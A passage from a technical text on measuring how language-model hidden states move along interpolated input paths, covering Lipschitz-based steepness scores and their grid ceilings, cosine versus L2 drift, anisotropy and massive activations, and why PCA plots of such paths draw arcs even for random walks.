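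An experimenter can compute both the Jacobian's largest stretch and its stretch along $u$. Castin and colleagues needed the largest stretch for an attention layer, whose Jacobian has about 5.9 billion entries for 100 tokens of 768 numbers each. To avoid writing it out, they repeatedly multiplied a vector by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, which gradually turns the vector towards the most stretched direction. Multiplying the Jacobian by $u$ once gives $J(x)\,u$ at a single point, without any grid step. Comparing the two stretches would show whether, at a peak in the profile, the model is sensitive to changes in general or to this particular change.

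### Dividing by the total change

Slopes from different models are hard to compare, because one model's hidden states may be much longer than another's. A longer state gives a longer step even if the model treats the inputs in the same way. Marro and colleagues, who followed the scores for "yes" and "no" rather than hidden states, divided the maximum slope by the amplitude, the difference between the highest and lowest score on the path:

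$$M = \frac{\max_\alpha |f'(\alpha)|}{\max_\alpha f(\alpha)-\min_\alpha f(\alpha)} .$$

If $f$ moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, $M$ is 1. The reciprocal of $M$ is the share of the path that the whole change would take at the steepest rate. $M$ averaged 6.2 across the six models, which corresponds to about 16% of the path.

Normalising in this way introduces a ceiling that comes from the grid. No single step can be larger than the amplitude. After division by the amplitude, a step is therefore at most 1, and dividing by the grid spacing gives

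$$M \le \frac{1}{\Delta\alpha}.$$

The largest slope a profile can show equals the number of steps in the path. That limit is 40 for the 40 steps Marro and colleagues used, 49 for the 50 evenly spaced values Janiak and colleagues used (which have 49 gaps between them), and 9 for the nine-step toy paths. Some software estimates each derivative from the points on either side (a central difference). This halves the limit, except at the ends of the path, because the estimate spans two steps.

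The ceiling has little effect on a wide boundary. If the whole change happens evenly over a tenth of the path, the slope is 10 and both grids recover it. If it happens over a thousandth of the path, the true slope is 1,000, but a 40-step grid gives at most 40 and a 49-step grid at most 49. A grid point inside the boundary splits the change between two steps, which can lower the result to half the ceiling. The same model could therefore score 22 in one study and 49 in another. Two models whose boundaries are both narrower than the grid spacing can get the same score even if one boundary is a hundred times sharper. A rising curve of sharpness against model size would also flatten near the ceiling, even if the true slopes kept increasing. Scores are safer to compare if they are far below the ceiling, or if the experimenter has recomputed them on a common grid by dropping points from the finer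 one. Refining the grid can also help to tell a steep slope from a true jump.

Janiak and colleagues divide by the final drift instead, because they take the maximum slope of the relative distance. This slope stays at or below 49 only if the drift never changes by more than its final value in one step. A trajectory whose drift jumped in one step from zero to one and a half times its final value would score 73.5. If the trajectory ended very close to its starting point, the divisor would be close to zero and the score could be arbitrarily large. Dividing by the largest distance between any two states on the path would keep the score at or below 49.

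The slope of the drift can also be smaller than the slope of the trajectory. By the triangle inequality, a step never changes the drift by more than the step distance, and a sideways step changes it very little. The difference is small on the toy staircase, where the steepest drift slope is 7.5 and the steepest step slope is 7.7, after dividing both by the distance between the endpoints. While a trajectory circled its starting state at a fixed distance, the drift slope would be zero however fast the state moved.

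A more serious weakness of normalising is that it removes the size of the change. A score that jumps from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same $M$ as one that jumps from 0 to 1. If the score stays near 0.98 and fluctuates by 0.001, one step may cover most of the amplitude, which puts $M$ near its maximum even though the score has barely changed. This may affect the averages of Marro and colleagues, since half of their questions concern a property that both objects have or neither has. The correct answer is then the same at both ends of the path, so the amplitude may be small. They themselves call the measure imperfect. Reporting the amplitude beside $M$, or leaving out paths where it is tiny, would remove most of the problem.

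These choices make the published numbers hard to compare directly. Marro and colleagues report the average of slopes taken from output scores, while Janiak and colleagues report the median of slopes taken from drift in the last layer. A value of 6 would therefore mean different things in the two studies, even if they used the same grid.

### How steep can attention be?

Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Without a limit on input size, theory therefore gives no maximum steepness that could serve as an absolute scale for a profile.

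Their argument is easiest to follow with tokens that are single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Attention replaces each $x_i$ with a weighted average of all the tokens, $f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j$. The weight $P_{ij}$ is proportional to $\exp(a\,x_i x_j)$, where $a$ comes from the learned parameters. If $x_i = 0$, all the exponentials equal 1, every token gets the same weight, and the output is the plain mean. The derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ at that point is

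$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

The variance measures how widely the tokens are spread, and it can be as large as one likes.

With $a = 1$ and the three tokens 0, 1 and −1, the derivative for the first token is 1. With 0, 10 and −10, it is 67. In the second case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.2 shifts nearly all the weight to the token at 10, so the output rises from 0 to about 8.5, close to its maximum of 10. Moving it to −0.2 takes the output to about −8.5. A single attention step, though built only from smooth functions, can therefore produce a steep rise between two nearly flat stretches.

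Real models do not receive arbitrarily large inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Mixed vectors are not in that set, but a straight line between two vectors of length at most $R$ never leaves the ball of radius $R$, so the bound covers them as well. Castin and colleagues add that the normalisation layer in front of attention keeps its inputs within a fixed radius, which depends only on that layer's parameters. On bounded inputs attention does have a Lipschitz constant. For masked attention, in which no position attends to later ones, they proved

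$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert \sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $R$ the maximum length of a token's vector, and $V$ and $A$ matrices of learned parameters. If both matrices have norm 1, then 10 tokens with $R = 1$ give a bound of 7.9. Increasing the number of tokens to 1,000 raises it to 77, and increasing $R$ to 10 instead raises it to 574. For large values, the bound grows with the square root of the length and the square of the radius.

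Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, using sequences of 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length. Fourth-root growth from 2 to 100 tokens is a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for square-root growth. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, the constant did grow with the square root, so the bound has the right form for the worst case. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the vectors in longer inputs were also larger.

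This growth with length arises when many positions attend strongly to one token, so that a small change to that token moves many outputs together. In a model with masked attention, no other position attends to the last token, so a patch there is not affected. A text sweep is still subject to the effect if it changes an early word and reads the mean of all the later states.

### From one layer to a measured path

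Bounds for a whole model are much looser than bounds for one layer. Finding the exact constant of a network is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually multiply the bounds of the parts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the two rules that apply to a transformer. A composition of functions has a constant of at most the product of their constants, and a sum of functions has a constant of at most the sum of their constants. A layer that adds an output with constant 2 to the residual stream therefore has a constant of at most 1 + 2 = 3, and a stack of 24 such layers has a constant of at most $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion.

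The product of the layers' constants is accurate only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. The product of their constants is 100, yet together they leave every vector unchanged. Loose bounds on the components make the product even larger. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, has a constant of 1/2, where earlier work had used 1. Halving the bound for each of 24 layers would divide the product by almost 17 million.

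*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound for individual layers, based on how attention spreads its weights over the tokens. On 5,000 images, this bound was tighter than earlier ones in every layer and head of a large vision transformer. It still bounds the rate of change in the worst direction at an input, so the rate along a given path can be much lower.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how far a theoretical bound can be from a model's measured behaviour. They modified the transformer to give it a global Lipschitz constant and limited its weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. When they loosened the limits until the accuracies matched, the bound rose to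 $10^{264}$, but the model's behaviour was far less extreme. Its largest internal value in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

A Lipschitz bound sets the smallest share of the path in which a given change can happen. The toy trajectories cover a straight-line distance of 1.41 while the input moves by 1. With a bound of 10, that change would need at least 14% of the path, and the staircase's slope of 10.8 would be impossible. A bound of $10^{264}$ allows both the even path and the staircase, because the change could happen in a stretch far too short for any computer to resolve.

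## What do cosine distance and drift from the start add?

A Lipschitz profile gives the size of each step but not its direction. A hidden state that moves away and returns can have the same profile as one that moves steadily away. Drift, the distance from the starting state, distinguishes these cases, although it can miss other differences between paths. Cosine distance ignores length, so comparing it with L2 distance shows whether a state has changed direction or only length.

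### Steps, drift and relative distance

When the step between neighbouring states is measured by angle instead of L2 distance, the result is the consecutive cosine distance:

$$c_k = 1-\frac{h_{k-1}\cdot h_k}{\lVert h_{k-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

*Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) uses this quantity as the step size in lists of concepts that people name, where "dog" to "shark" is a longer step than "cat" to "dog". Replacing $h_{k-1}$ with $h_0$ gives the cosine drift, which is 0 for states that point in the same direction, 1 for states at a right angle and 2 for opposite states. Some papers halve this value, including *SAHOO* (2026), which tracks how far a model's answers move from a baseline answer and counts a right angle as 0.5.

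The name "relative distance" covers two formulas. Let $A$ be the hidden state at $\alpha = 0$, $B$ the one at $\alpha = 1$ and $h$ the current one. Janiak and colleagues divide the drift by its final value, while other experimenters compare the distances to both ends:

$$R_{\text{one}} = \frac{\lVert h-A\rVert}{\lVert B-A\rVert}, \qquad R_{\text{two}} = \frac{\lVert h-A\rVert}{\lVert h-A\rVert+\lVert h-B\rVert}.$$

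The two formulas agree everywhere on the straight line between $A$ and $B$ but can differ greatly away from it. If $A$ and $B$ are 1 apart and the trajectory passes through a state 10 away from both, the one-ended form gives 10, which clearly indicates a detour. The two-ended form gives 0.5, the same value it gives for a state halfway between $A$ and $B$.

Three toy paths show how the curves compare. Two are from earlier, the even path and the one with a single 74-degree jump. The third covers the same quarter-circle in nine steps, with 38-degree jumps at the third and seventh steps and 2-degree turns at each of the others.

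| Rise in the curve | Even path: first, middle and last third | One jump | Two jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 drift, one-ended | 0.37, 0.34, 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46, 0.39 |
| L2 drift, two-ended | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Cosine drift | 0.13, 0.37, 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.25, 0.60 |

A single large jump is visible in every row. Cosine drift makes the even path look as if it began with a plateau, and it makes the second of two equal jumps look more than twice as large as the first. One-ended L2 drift has a weak bias in the opposite direction.

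The bias of L2 drift gets worse when jumps go in unrelated directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with a thousand dimensions. Three perpendicular jumps of length 1 take the state to distances of 1, 1.41 and 1.73 from the start. The one-ended curve rises by 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, and the two-ended curve by 0.41, 0.17 and 0.41, although the jumps are equally long. The heights of the stairs are therefore a poor guide to the sizes of the jumps, and measuring those sizes requires the step distances.

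### Why cosine distances do not add up

The nine consecutive cosine distances sum to 0.137 on the even path and 0.729 on the one-jump path, yet both paths end at a cosine drift of exactly 1. The sums can be smaller than the drift because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the steps along a path never add up to less than the distance between its ends, which ordinary distances obey.

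The reason is that for a small angle $\theta$, in radians, $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$. If a path turns by a total angle $\Theta$ in $n$ equal steps, the sum is about

$$n\cdot\frac{(\Theta/n)^2}{2}=\frac{\Theta^2}{2n},$$

which falls towards zero as the grid gets finer. For a quarter turn, 9 steps give 0.137, 90 steps give 0.0137 and 900 steps give 0.0014. Squared distances behave in the same way. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, where the squared distance from end to end is 4 but the two squared steps sum to only 2. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared L2 distance, so it inherits the problem.

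Squaring also exaggerates spikes. On the one-jump path, the largest L2 step is 34 times the median, but the largest cosine step is about 1,190 times the median. Two experimenters could therefore disagree about how large the jump is in the same trajectory just because they plotted different distances.

Adding up angles instead, each the arccosine of a cosine similarity, fixes this problem. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves that the angle obeys the triangle inequality, and *Fubini Study geometry of representation drift in high dimensional data* (2026) builds a cumulative drift from successive angles. Both toy paths then total 90 degrees, the same as the angle between their ends. A path that turned back on itself would have a larger total.

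On a very fine grid with a step of 0.01 degrees, the cosine distance is about 0.000000015, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero when subtracting the cosine from 1. The angle can be computed without this subtraction by scaling both vectors to length one, taking the L2 distance $\ell$ between them and using $2\arcsin(\ell/2)$. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) calls $\ell$ the chordal distance. Because $\ell$ also obeys the triangle inequality, it can replace cosine distance directly.

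### When drift stays flat while the state moves

Drift stays constant while a state circles its starting point, so it sets only loose limits on how far the state moves. If $d_k$ is the L2 drift after step $k$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d_k-d_{k-1}| \;\le\; \lVert h_k-h_{k-1}\rVert \;\le\; d_k+d_{k-1}.$$

If the drift stays at 10, a single step may be as long as 20, because the state could cross to the opposite side of a sphere centered on its starting point.

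*Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (Russell, 2026) splits each step into a radial part, which points away from the start, and a tangential part at right angles to it. At a distance of 10 from the start, a purely tangential step of length 1 raises the drift only to $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. Russell expects radial movement to level off, because a bounded measure such as cosine distance cannot keep growing, while tangential movement can continue indefinitely. Two trajectories from the same start can therefore move apart while staying equally far from it. The argument is geometric, and Russell leaves experiments for later.

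Drift and step distance have to be read together. Where drift is flat, small steps indicate a plateau, while large steps mean the state is moving but staying about the same distance from its starting point. A drift curve can also level off without the state slowing down. After $n$ equal steps at right angles to each other, the drift is $\sqrt n$ times the step length, so a path of 100 such steps reaches half its final drift after 25.

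Measuring the distance to more than one reference state narrows down where the trajectory is. In one experiment, Janiak and colleagues compared each output state with the outputs of three prompts. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts, they also plotted the difference between the scores of the two competing next words, and it changed in much the same way as the drift. At least in those cases, the drift reflected a change that mattered to the model's prediction.

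### Path efficiency and smoothness scores

Path efficiency combines the two kinds of distance in one number, the straight-line distance between the ends divided by the length of the path:

$$E=\frac{\lVert h_N-h_0\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert h_k-h_{k-1}\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the state moved in a straight line. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this ratio for the path across tokens in a model's middle layer. Papers on the path across layers often use the inverse, the length-to-chord ratio. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports it along with the angles between successive steps, and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* finds straighter paths at the ends of sentences.

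On an input path, efficiency measures straightness, not smoothness. The even toy path scores 1.414/1.569 = 0.90, while the one-jump path scores higher, 1.414/1.483 = 0.95, because its 74-degree jump cuts across the circle and shortens the path. A state that stayed at $A$ for half the path and then jumped directly to $B$ would score 1, the maximum. The score also depends on the grid, since adding points can lengthen the measured path but never shorten it.

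The same weakness affects a score for sentence autoencoders, networks that compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild the sentence from it. In *LlaMaVAE*, Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) mixed the vectors of two sentences in steps of 0.1 and turned each mixture back into text. They define interpolation smoothness as the distance in meaning between the two original sentences divided by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences on the path. One path led from "Mars contains ice" through "Mars is a planet" and "oxygen is a kind of substance" to "food is a kind of substance", and scored 0.30. Average scores on four text collections ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Repeated sentences add nothing to the sum, so a decoder that printed the first sentence five times and the last one six times would score 1.

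A score for evenness needs to penalise uneven steps. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018) does this with pictures of lines at different angles. It matches each intermediate picture to the most similar real one and counts a path as perfectly smooth if the line turns at a constant rate. Text has no equivalent of the angle to measure against, except when the inputs vary by a quantity such as a number or date.

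Another approach is to measure how fluent the intermediate texts are. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) mixed the internal vectors of two real texts, decoded the mixtures and measured their perplexity with GPT-2 Large. Perplexity peaks where the decoder produces nonsense, so it can reveal empty regions between texts. But it doesn't measure how far the text moved from one step to the next, so it misses a jump between two fluent sentences. Repetitive text can also have a low perplexity. In one of their training runs, generated text had a perplexity of 38, close to the 26 of real text, but scored only 0.4 out of 100 on MAUVE because the model had collapsed into uniform output.

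### When only the length changes

Cosine and L2 distance can disagree about the same two states, and the relation between them shows where the disagreement comes from:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\big(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert\big)^2+2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The squared L2 distance between two states is the squared difference in their lengths, plus their cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of their lengths. If the L2 steps spike but the angles don't, either the state suddenly changed length or it was already so long that a small turn moved it a large distance.

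The length of a hidden-state vector can carry information that cosine distance ignores. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tries to distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong ones by how its hidden states move across tokens and layers. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, scores built from L2 distances worked far better than cosine versions, which sometimes fell below chance. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a specialised mathematics model, the cosine versions could match or beat the L2 scores.

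*From Direction to Magnitude* (Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas, 2026) compared the trajectories a model produced under different system prompts, one of which gave it an identity. In the base version of Gemma-4-E4B, angles alone separated the identity prompt from the others (p = 0.002). In the instruction-tuned version, angles no longer separated them (p = 0.439), but L2 distances still did (p = 0.042). The L2 result is only modest evidence, and two models with other kinds of training did not show this shift from angles to distances.

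There is an argument for using angles to compare states after the last layer. Most current models normalise these states before computing the next-token probabilities, so a change in length alone has almost no effect on the prediction. Length still matters in earlier layers, for the same reason that the norm dip matters.

### A large shared mean vector

Hidden states from one layer usually point in similar directions, even when the texts are unrelated. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity of random pairs of states in three code models. Even at the layer where the directions were most spread out, the average was 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder.

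A simple explanation is that every state contains the same large vector, the mean, plus a smaller part specific to that state. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states for each token type and took the mean of those averages. In GPT-2, the length of this mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the distance from the averages for individual token types to the mean was only about 0.3 times the mean's length.

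When the shared mean $\mu$ is much longer than the differences between states, the cosine distance between two states is approximately

$$1-\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part of their difference at right angles to $\mu$. Cosine drift then follows the square of the L2 drift. If the state moves along a straight line at constant speed, the rescaled cosine drift is $\alpha^2$, which is only 0.01 a tenth of the way along and 0.25 at the halfway point. The flat beginning looks like a plateau but comes entirely from the choice of distance. Plotting angles makes the curve nearly straight again.

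Another option is centring, which means subtracting the mean from every state before computing cosines. In a set of cluster centres from the small model Pythia-160m, centring lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.362 to 0.002 (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026). Centring does not change L2 distances, because subtracting the same vector from two states leaves their difference intact. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites this as an advantage of distance-based measures. The distances can change, however, if the states are rescaled to length one after centring.

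The mean used for centring has to come from other texts. Suppose an experimenter centres a straight, even trajectory on its own mean, which is its midpoint. The centred states then lie on a line through the origin, with the first half pointing one way and the second half pointing the other. The cosine drift therefore jumps from 0 to 2 at the midpoint, even though the states move evenly. A mean from a large body of text carries less risk, but the centred states would still change direction abruptly if the trajectory passed close to that mean.

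Even with a proper mean, centring does not always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) checked how well the geometry of a model's hidden states for 169 demographic groups matched survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But for comparisons between groups of the same type, it lowered the correlation in all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study needed these same-type comparisons, so it kept the raw states.

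A shared mean creates a further problem for mean-pooled states when the number of tokens changes along a text sweep. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is specific to each one and leaves the shared vector untouched. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected similarity of two texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},$$

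where $\rho$ compares the squared size of the token-specific part with that of the shared vector. They confirmed the effect of length on random vectors, without any model. With their settings, $\rho$ is about 41, so two random ten-token texts have an expected similarity of 0.20 and two of 100 tokens have one of 0.71. A sweep that gradually lengthens its text can therefore show shrinking cosine steps for reasons unrelated to meaning.

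### A few very large dimensions

A few coordinates account for some of the shared vector's length. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives a common definition of a massive activation, which is a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median. Such values appear in a few fixed dimensions and on particular tokens, most often the start-of-text marker. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of this first token's state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. In Pythia 410M, the growth began at layer 5 whatever the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's state then keeps nearly the same direction for different inputs.

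This usually doesn't affect the last token's state, but it does affect the mean over tokens. Suppose the first of ten tokens has a state of length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The first state contributes a vector of length 100 to the mean. Even if the other nine states all reversed direction, the mean would move by at most 1.8, a cosine distance of about 0.0002. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that mean-pooled states had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, until he left out the first position. L2 distance is safer here because, if the two texts start with the same token, that token's state is identical in both and cancels out.

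Large dimensions can also distort comparisons at a single position. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few "rogue dimensions" with large means and high variance dominate cosine similarity. Its proposed fixes include standardising each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and comparing the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values.

Unlike centring, standardising changes L2 curves as well. Suppose one coordinate rises evenly by 100 along the path and another jumps by 10 at the halfway point. The jump raises the relative L2 drift only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the standard deviations of the two coordinates in ordinary text are 50 and 5, standardising gives them equal weight, and the same jump raises the drift from 0.35 to 0.79. This could reveal a real event or inflate a trivial one, depending on what the model does with the second coordinate.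 The standard deviations should come from other texts, because using those of the path itself would magnify coordinates that hardly move.

Standardising affects some real comparisons more than others. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), the rank correlation between Llama 2's cosine-based scores before and after standardising was 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), the large dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words, and most of them are not unusual in earlier layers. A correction therefore has to be computed separately for each layer, and at the last layer it reduces the weight of dimensions the model uses.

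An experimenter can examine a spike before deciding whether to rescale. A squared L2 step is the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates, so the coordinates responsible are easy to list. If one coordinate accounts for most of the spike, the experimenter can hold it at its earlier value while the later layers run and see whether the model's prediction depends on it.

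## What does a PCA plot of the path show, and when is its arc an artefact?

Step distance and drift reduce each hidden state to a single number, so they don't show which direction the path turns. A PCA plot keeps two or three coordinates per state, so it can show the path as a curve. The curve is easy to over-interpret, because paths with no special structure also produce neat arcs.

### From hidden states to a curve

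Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the unit-length direction that captures the most variance in the data. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and later components continue in the same way. For an input path, the experimenter stacks the $N+1$ hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$, then takes four steps.

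1. Centre the states on their own mean: $\tilde h_i = h_i - \bar h$.
2. Decompose the centred matrix into $\tilde H = U\Sigma V^{T}$ (the singular value decomposition). The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are the principal components. The diagonal entries $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $\Sigma$ measure how widely the states spread along them.
3. Project each state onto the first two or three components, $z_{ik} = \tilde h_i \cdot v_k$, and plot the results.
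4. Report the share of the variance that each component explains, $\rho_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$.

For the three states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first component runs along the diagonal from the first state to the last and explains 75% of the variance. The second explains the other 25% and separates the middle state from the two ends. PCA determines each component only up to its sign, so the same three states can appear as an arch or a valley, running left to right or right to left.

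### Which states set the axes

Fitting PCA to a single path gives the two axes that show that path with the least loss. A second path fitted separately gets different axes, so positions and directions can't be compared between the two plots. Both plots may show an arc even if the paths bend in unrelated directions.

Fitting one PCA to many paths gives them common axes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) does this for small transformers at successive points in their training, with one fit for all the training runs. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) applies PCA to hidden states from a corpus of about 9,800 reasoning trajectories. The axes of a joint fit can follow differences between the paths instead of movement along them. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which plots the course of dialogues, the first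 component correlated with the turn number (r = −0.48), but the second mostly reflected which model had produced the text (model identity accounted for 43% of its variance). Subtracting each path's mean before the fit removes constant differences between paths.

A third option is to fit the axes to an independent set of hidden states, such as those from ordinary text. The axes then stay the same across experiments and don't depend on the path under study. But if the path runs mostly at right angles to these axes, a long movement looks like a small cluster of points, so such a cluster is only weak evidence of a plateau.

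### Why unstructured paths draw arcs

The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the states. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, give the formula. If $D$ is the matrix of squared L2 distances between $n$ points, the dot products of the centred points are

$$G = -\tfrac12\, C D C, \qquad C = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T},$$

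where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The eigenvectors of $G$ then give the plotted coordinates, apart from a scale factor for each axis.

Now suppose that every step of a trajectory has the same length and is at right angles to every other step. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. For a finely spaced path, the first two coordinates are then

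$$z_1(\alpha) \propto \cos(\pi\alpha), \qquad z_2(\alpha) \propto \cos(2\pi\alpha).$$

The first coordinate falls steadily from one end of the path to the other. The second falls from its maximum to its minimum at the midpoint, then rises back to its maximum. Since $\cos(2\pi\alpha) = 2\cos^2(\pi\alpha) - 1$, plotting the two against each other gives a parabola. Similarly, because $\cos 3x = 4\cos^3 x - 3\cos x$, plotting the first coordinate against the third gives an S-shaped curve.

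A random walk in a space with many dimensions behaves almost exactly like this, because its steps are nearly perpendicular by chance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk the $k$-th component explains a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 60.8% for the first component, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third. They simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and both the shares and the curves matched the theory closely.

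Input paths are much shorter than that, but length makes little difference. With equal perpendicular steps, the first two components still explain 60.8% and 15.2% of the variance for 50 states, and 61.9% and 15.9% for ten. A two-dimensional plot can therefore explain three quarters of the variance even when the path never moves in the same direction twice, so a figure that high is not evidence that a trajectory is simple.

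Other relations between distance and position change the arc slightly. Diaconis and colleagues studied a case in which the dissimilarity between points, $1 - e^{-|x-y|}$, levels off as they get further apart. The first two coordinates are then approximately $\sin(3.67(\alpha - \tfrac12))$ and, apart from a constant, $\cos(6.39(\alpha - \tfrac12))$. The random-walk coordinates have the same form, with 3.14 and 6.28 in place of 3.67 and 6.39. Because 3.67 is greater than 3.14, the first coordinate reaches its extremes just before the ends of the path, so the tips of the curve bend inwards and the arc becomes a horseshoe. The second coordinate is also no longer a quadratic function of the first. Diaconis and colleagues correct earlier claims on this point.

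A straight trajectory has no second component, so an arc means that the hidden state left the straight line, but random changes can be enough to produce one. When an experimenter patches in linear mixtures, the residual stream carries their steady movement from $a$ to $b$ forward, and the later layers add their own changes to it. If those changes amount to a random walk, the steady movement raises the first component's share of the variance but leaves the second coordinate at $\cos(2\pi\alpha)$, because it adds nothing symmetrical about the midpoint. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this pattern in the parameters of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, during training. The first component explained more of the variance than it would for a random walk, yet the plotted paths looked almost identical to random walks, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards.

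Smoothness alone can often produce such shapes. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes wave-like components in smooth data that contain no oscillation. In their commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording add that very different data can have the same principal components, and illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Arcs that the experimenter makes

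Spherical interpolation places the input vectors on a circular arc before the model processes them. If the endpoints are 90 degrees apart, PCA of the inputs alone gives a smooth arc, with about 96% of the variance on the first component and 4% on the second. When the experimenter patches these vectors into the residual stream, the arc can still be present at the last layer. If each layer added the same vector at every α, the recorded states would form the same arc, shifted by a constant.

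Linear mixtures of the two inputs start on a straight line, but scaling the recorded states to length one bends that line into an arc too. Plotting the inputs beside the hidden states, with the same scaling, shows how much of the curve is already in the scaled inputs.

The ratio of an arc's height to its width gives a clue to its origin. The ratio is about a fifth for a quarter-circle and a half for the random-walk parabola. Both axes should have the same scale, because plotting software often stretches each one separately to fill the frame, which hides this difference.

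### What jumps look like

The even toy path and the one with a single 74-degree jump lie on the same quarter-circle, and PCA gives the same two axes for both. A smooth curve through the points would look identical in the two plots, but the even path has ten points at regular intervals along the arc, while the other has five crowded at each end and none in between.

The variance shares would be misleading here because a high share doesn't distinguish even movement from a jump. The first component explains 95.2% of the variance on the even path and 99.8% on the path with the jump. It would explain 100% for a trajectory that jumped between two fixed states, and also for one that moved evenly along a straight line.

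In practice the hidden state still moves a little on each plateau, and a plot can show more of that movement on one plateau than on the other. Diaconis and colleagues analysed a model with two groups of points, in which dissimilarity grows with separation inside each group but is constant between groups. They used it to explain why each party formed its own horseshoe in a plot of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, based on their votes in 2005. In their model, the first component separates the groups, the second varies only inside one group and the third only inside the other. If a trajectory with one jump followed this pattern, a two-dimensional plot could show one plateau as a line and the other as a dot, even though the state moved equally on both. The second and third components have equal shares of the variance in the model, so PCA may also return any mixture of the two.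 A three-dimensional plot would show the movement on both plateaus.

A staircase with three plateaus produces three clusters. If the two jumps are equally long and at right angles, the clusters sit at the corners of a right-angled triangle, like the three states in the worked example, and a smooth line through them is again an arch. If the second jump continues in the direction of the first, the clusters lie on a straight line. If it reverses the first, the last cluster falls on top of the first. A Lipschitz profile would have the same two peaks in all three cases, so the PCA plot adds information about the direction of the second jump.

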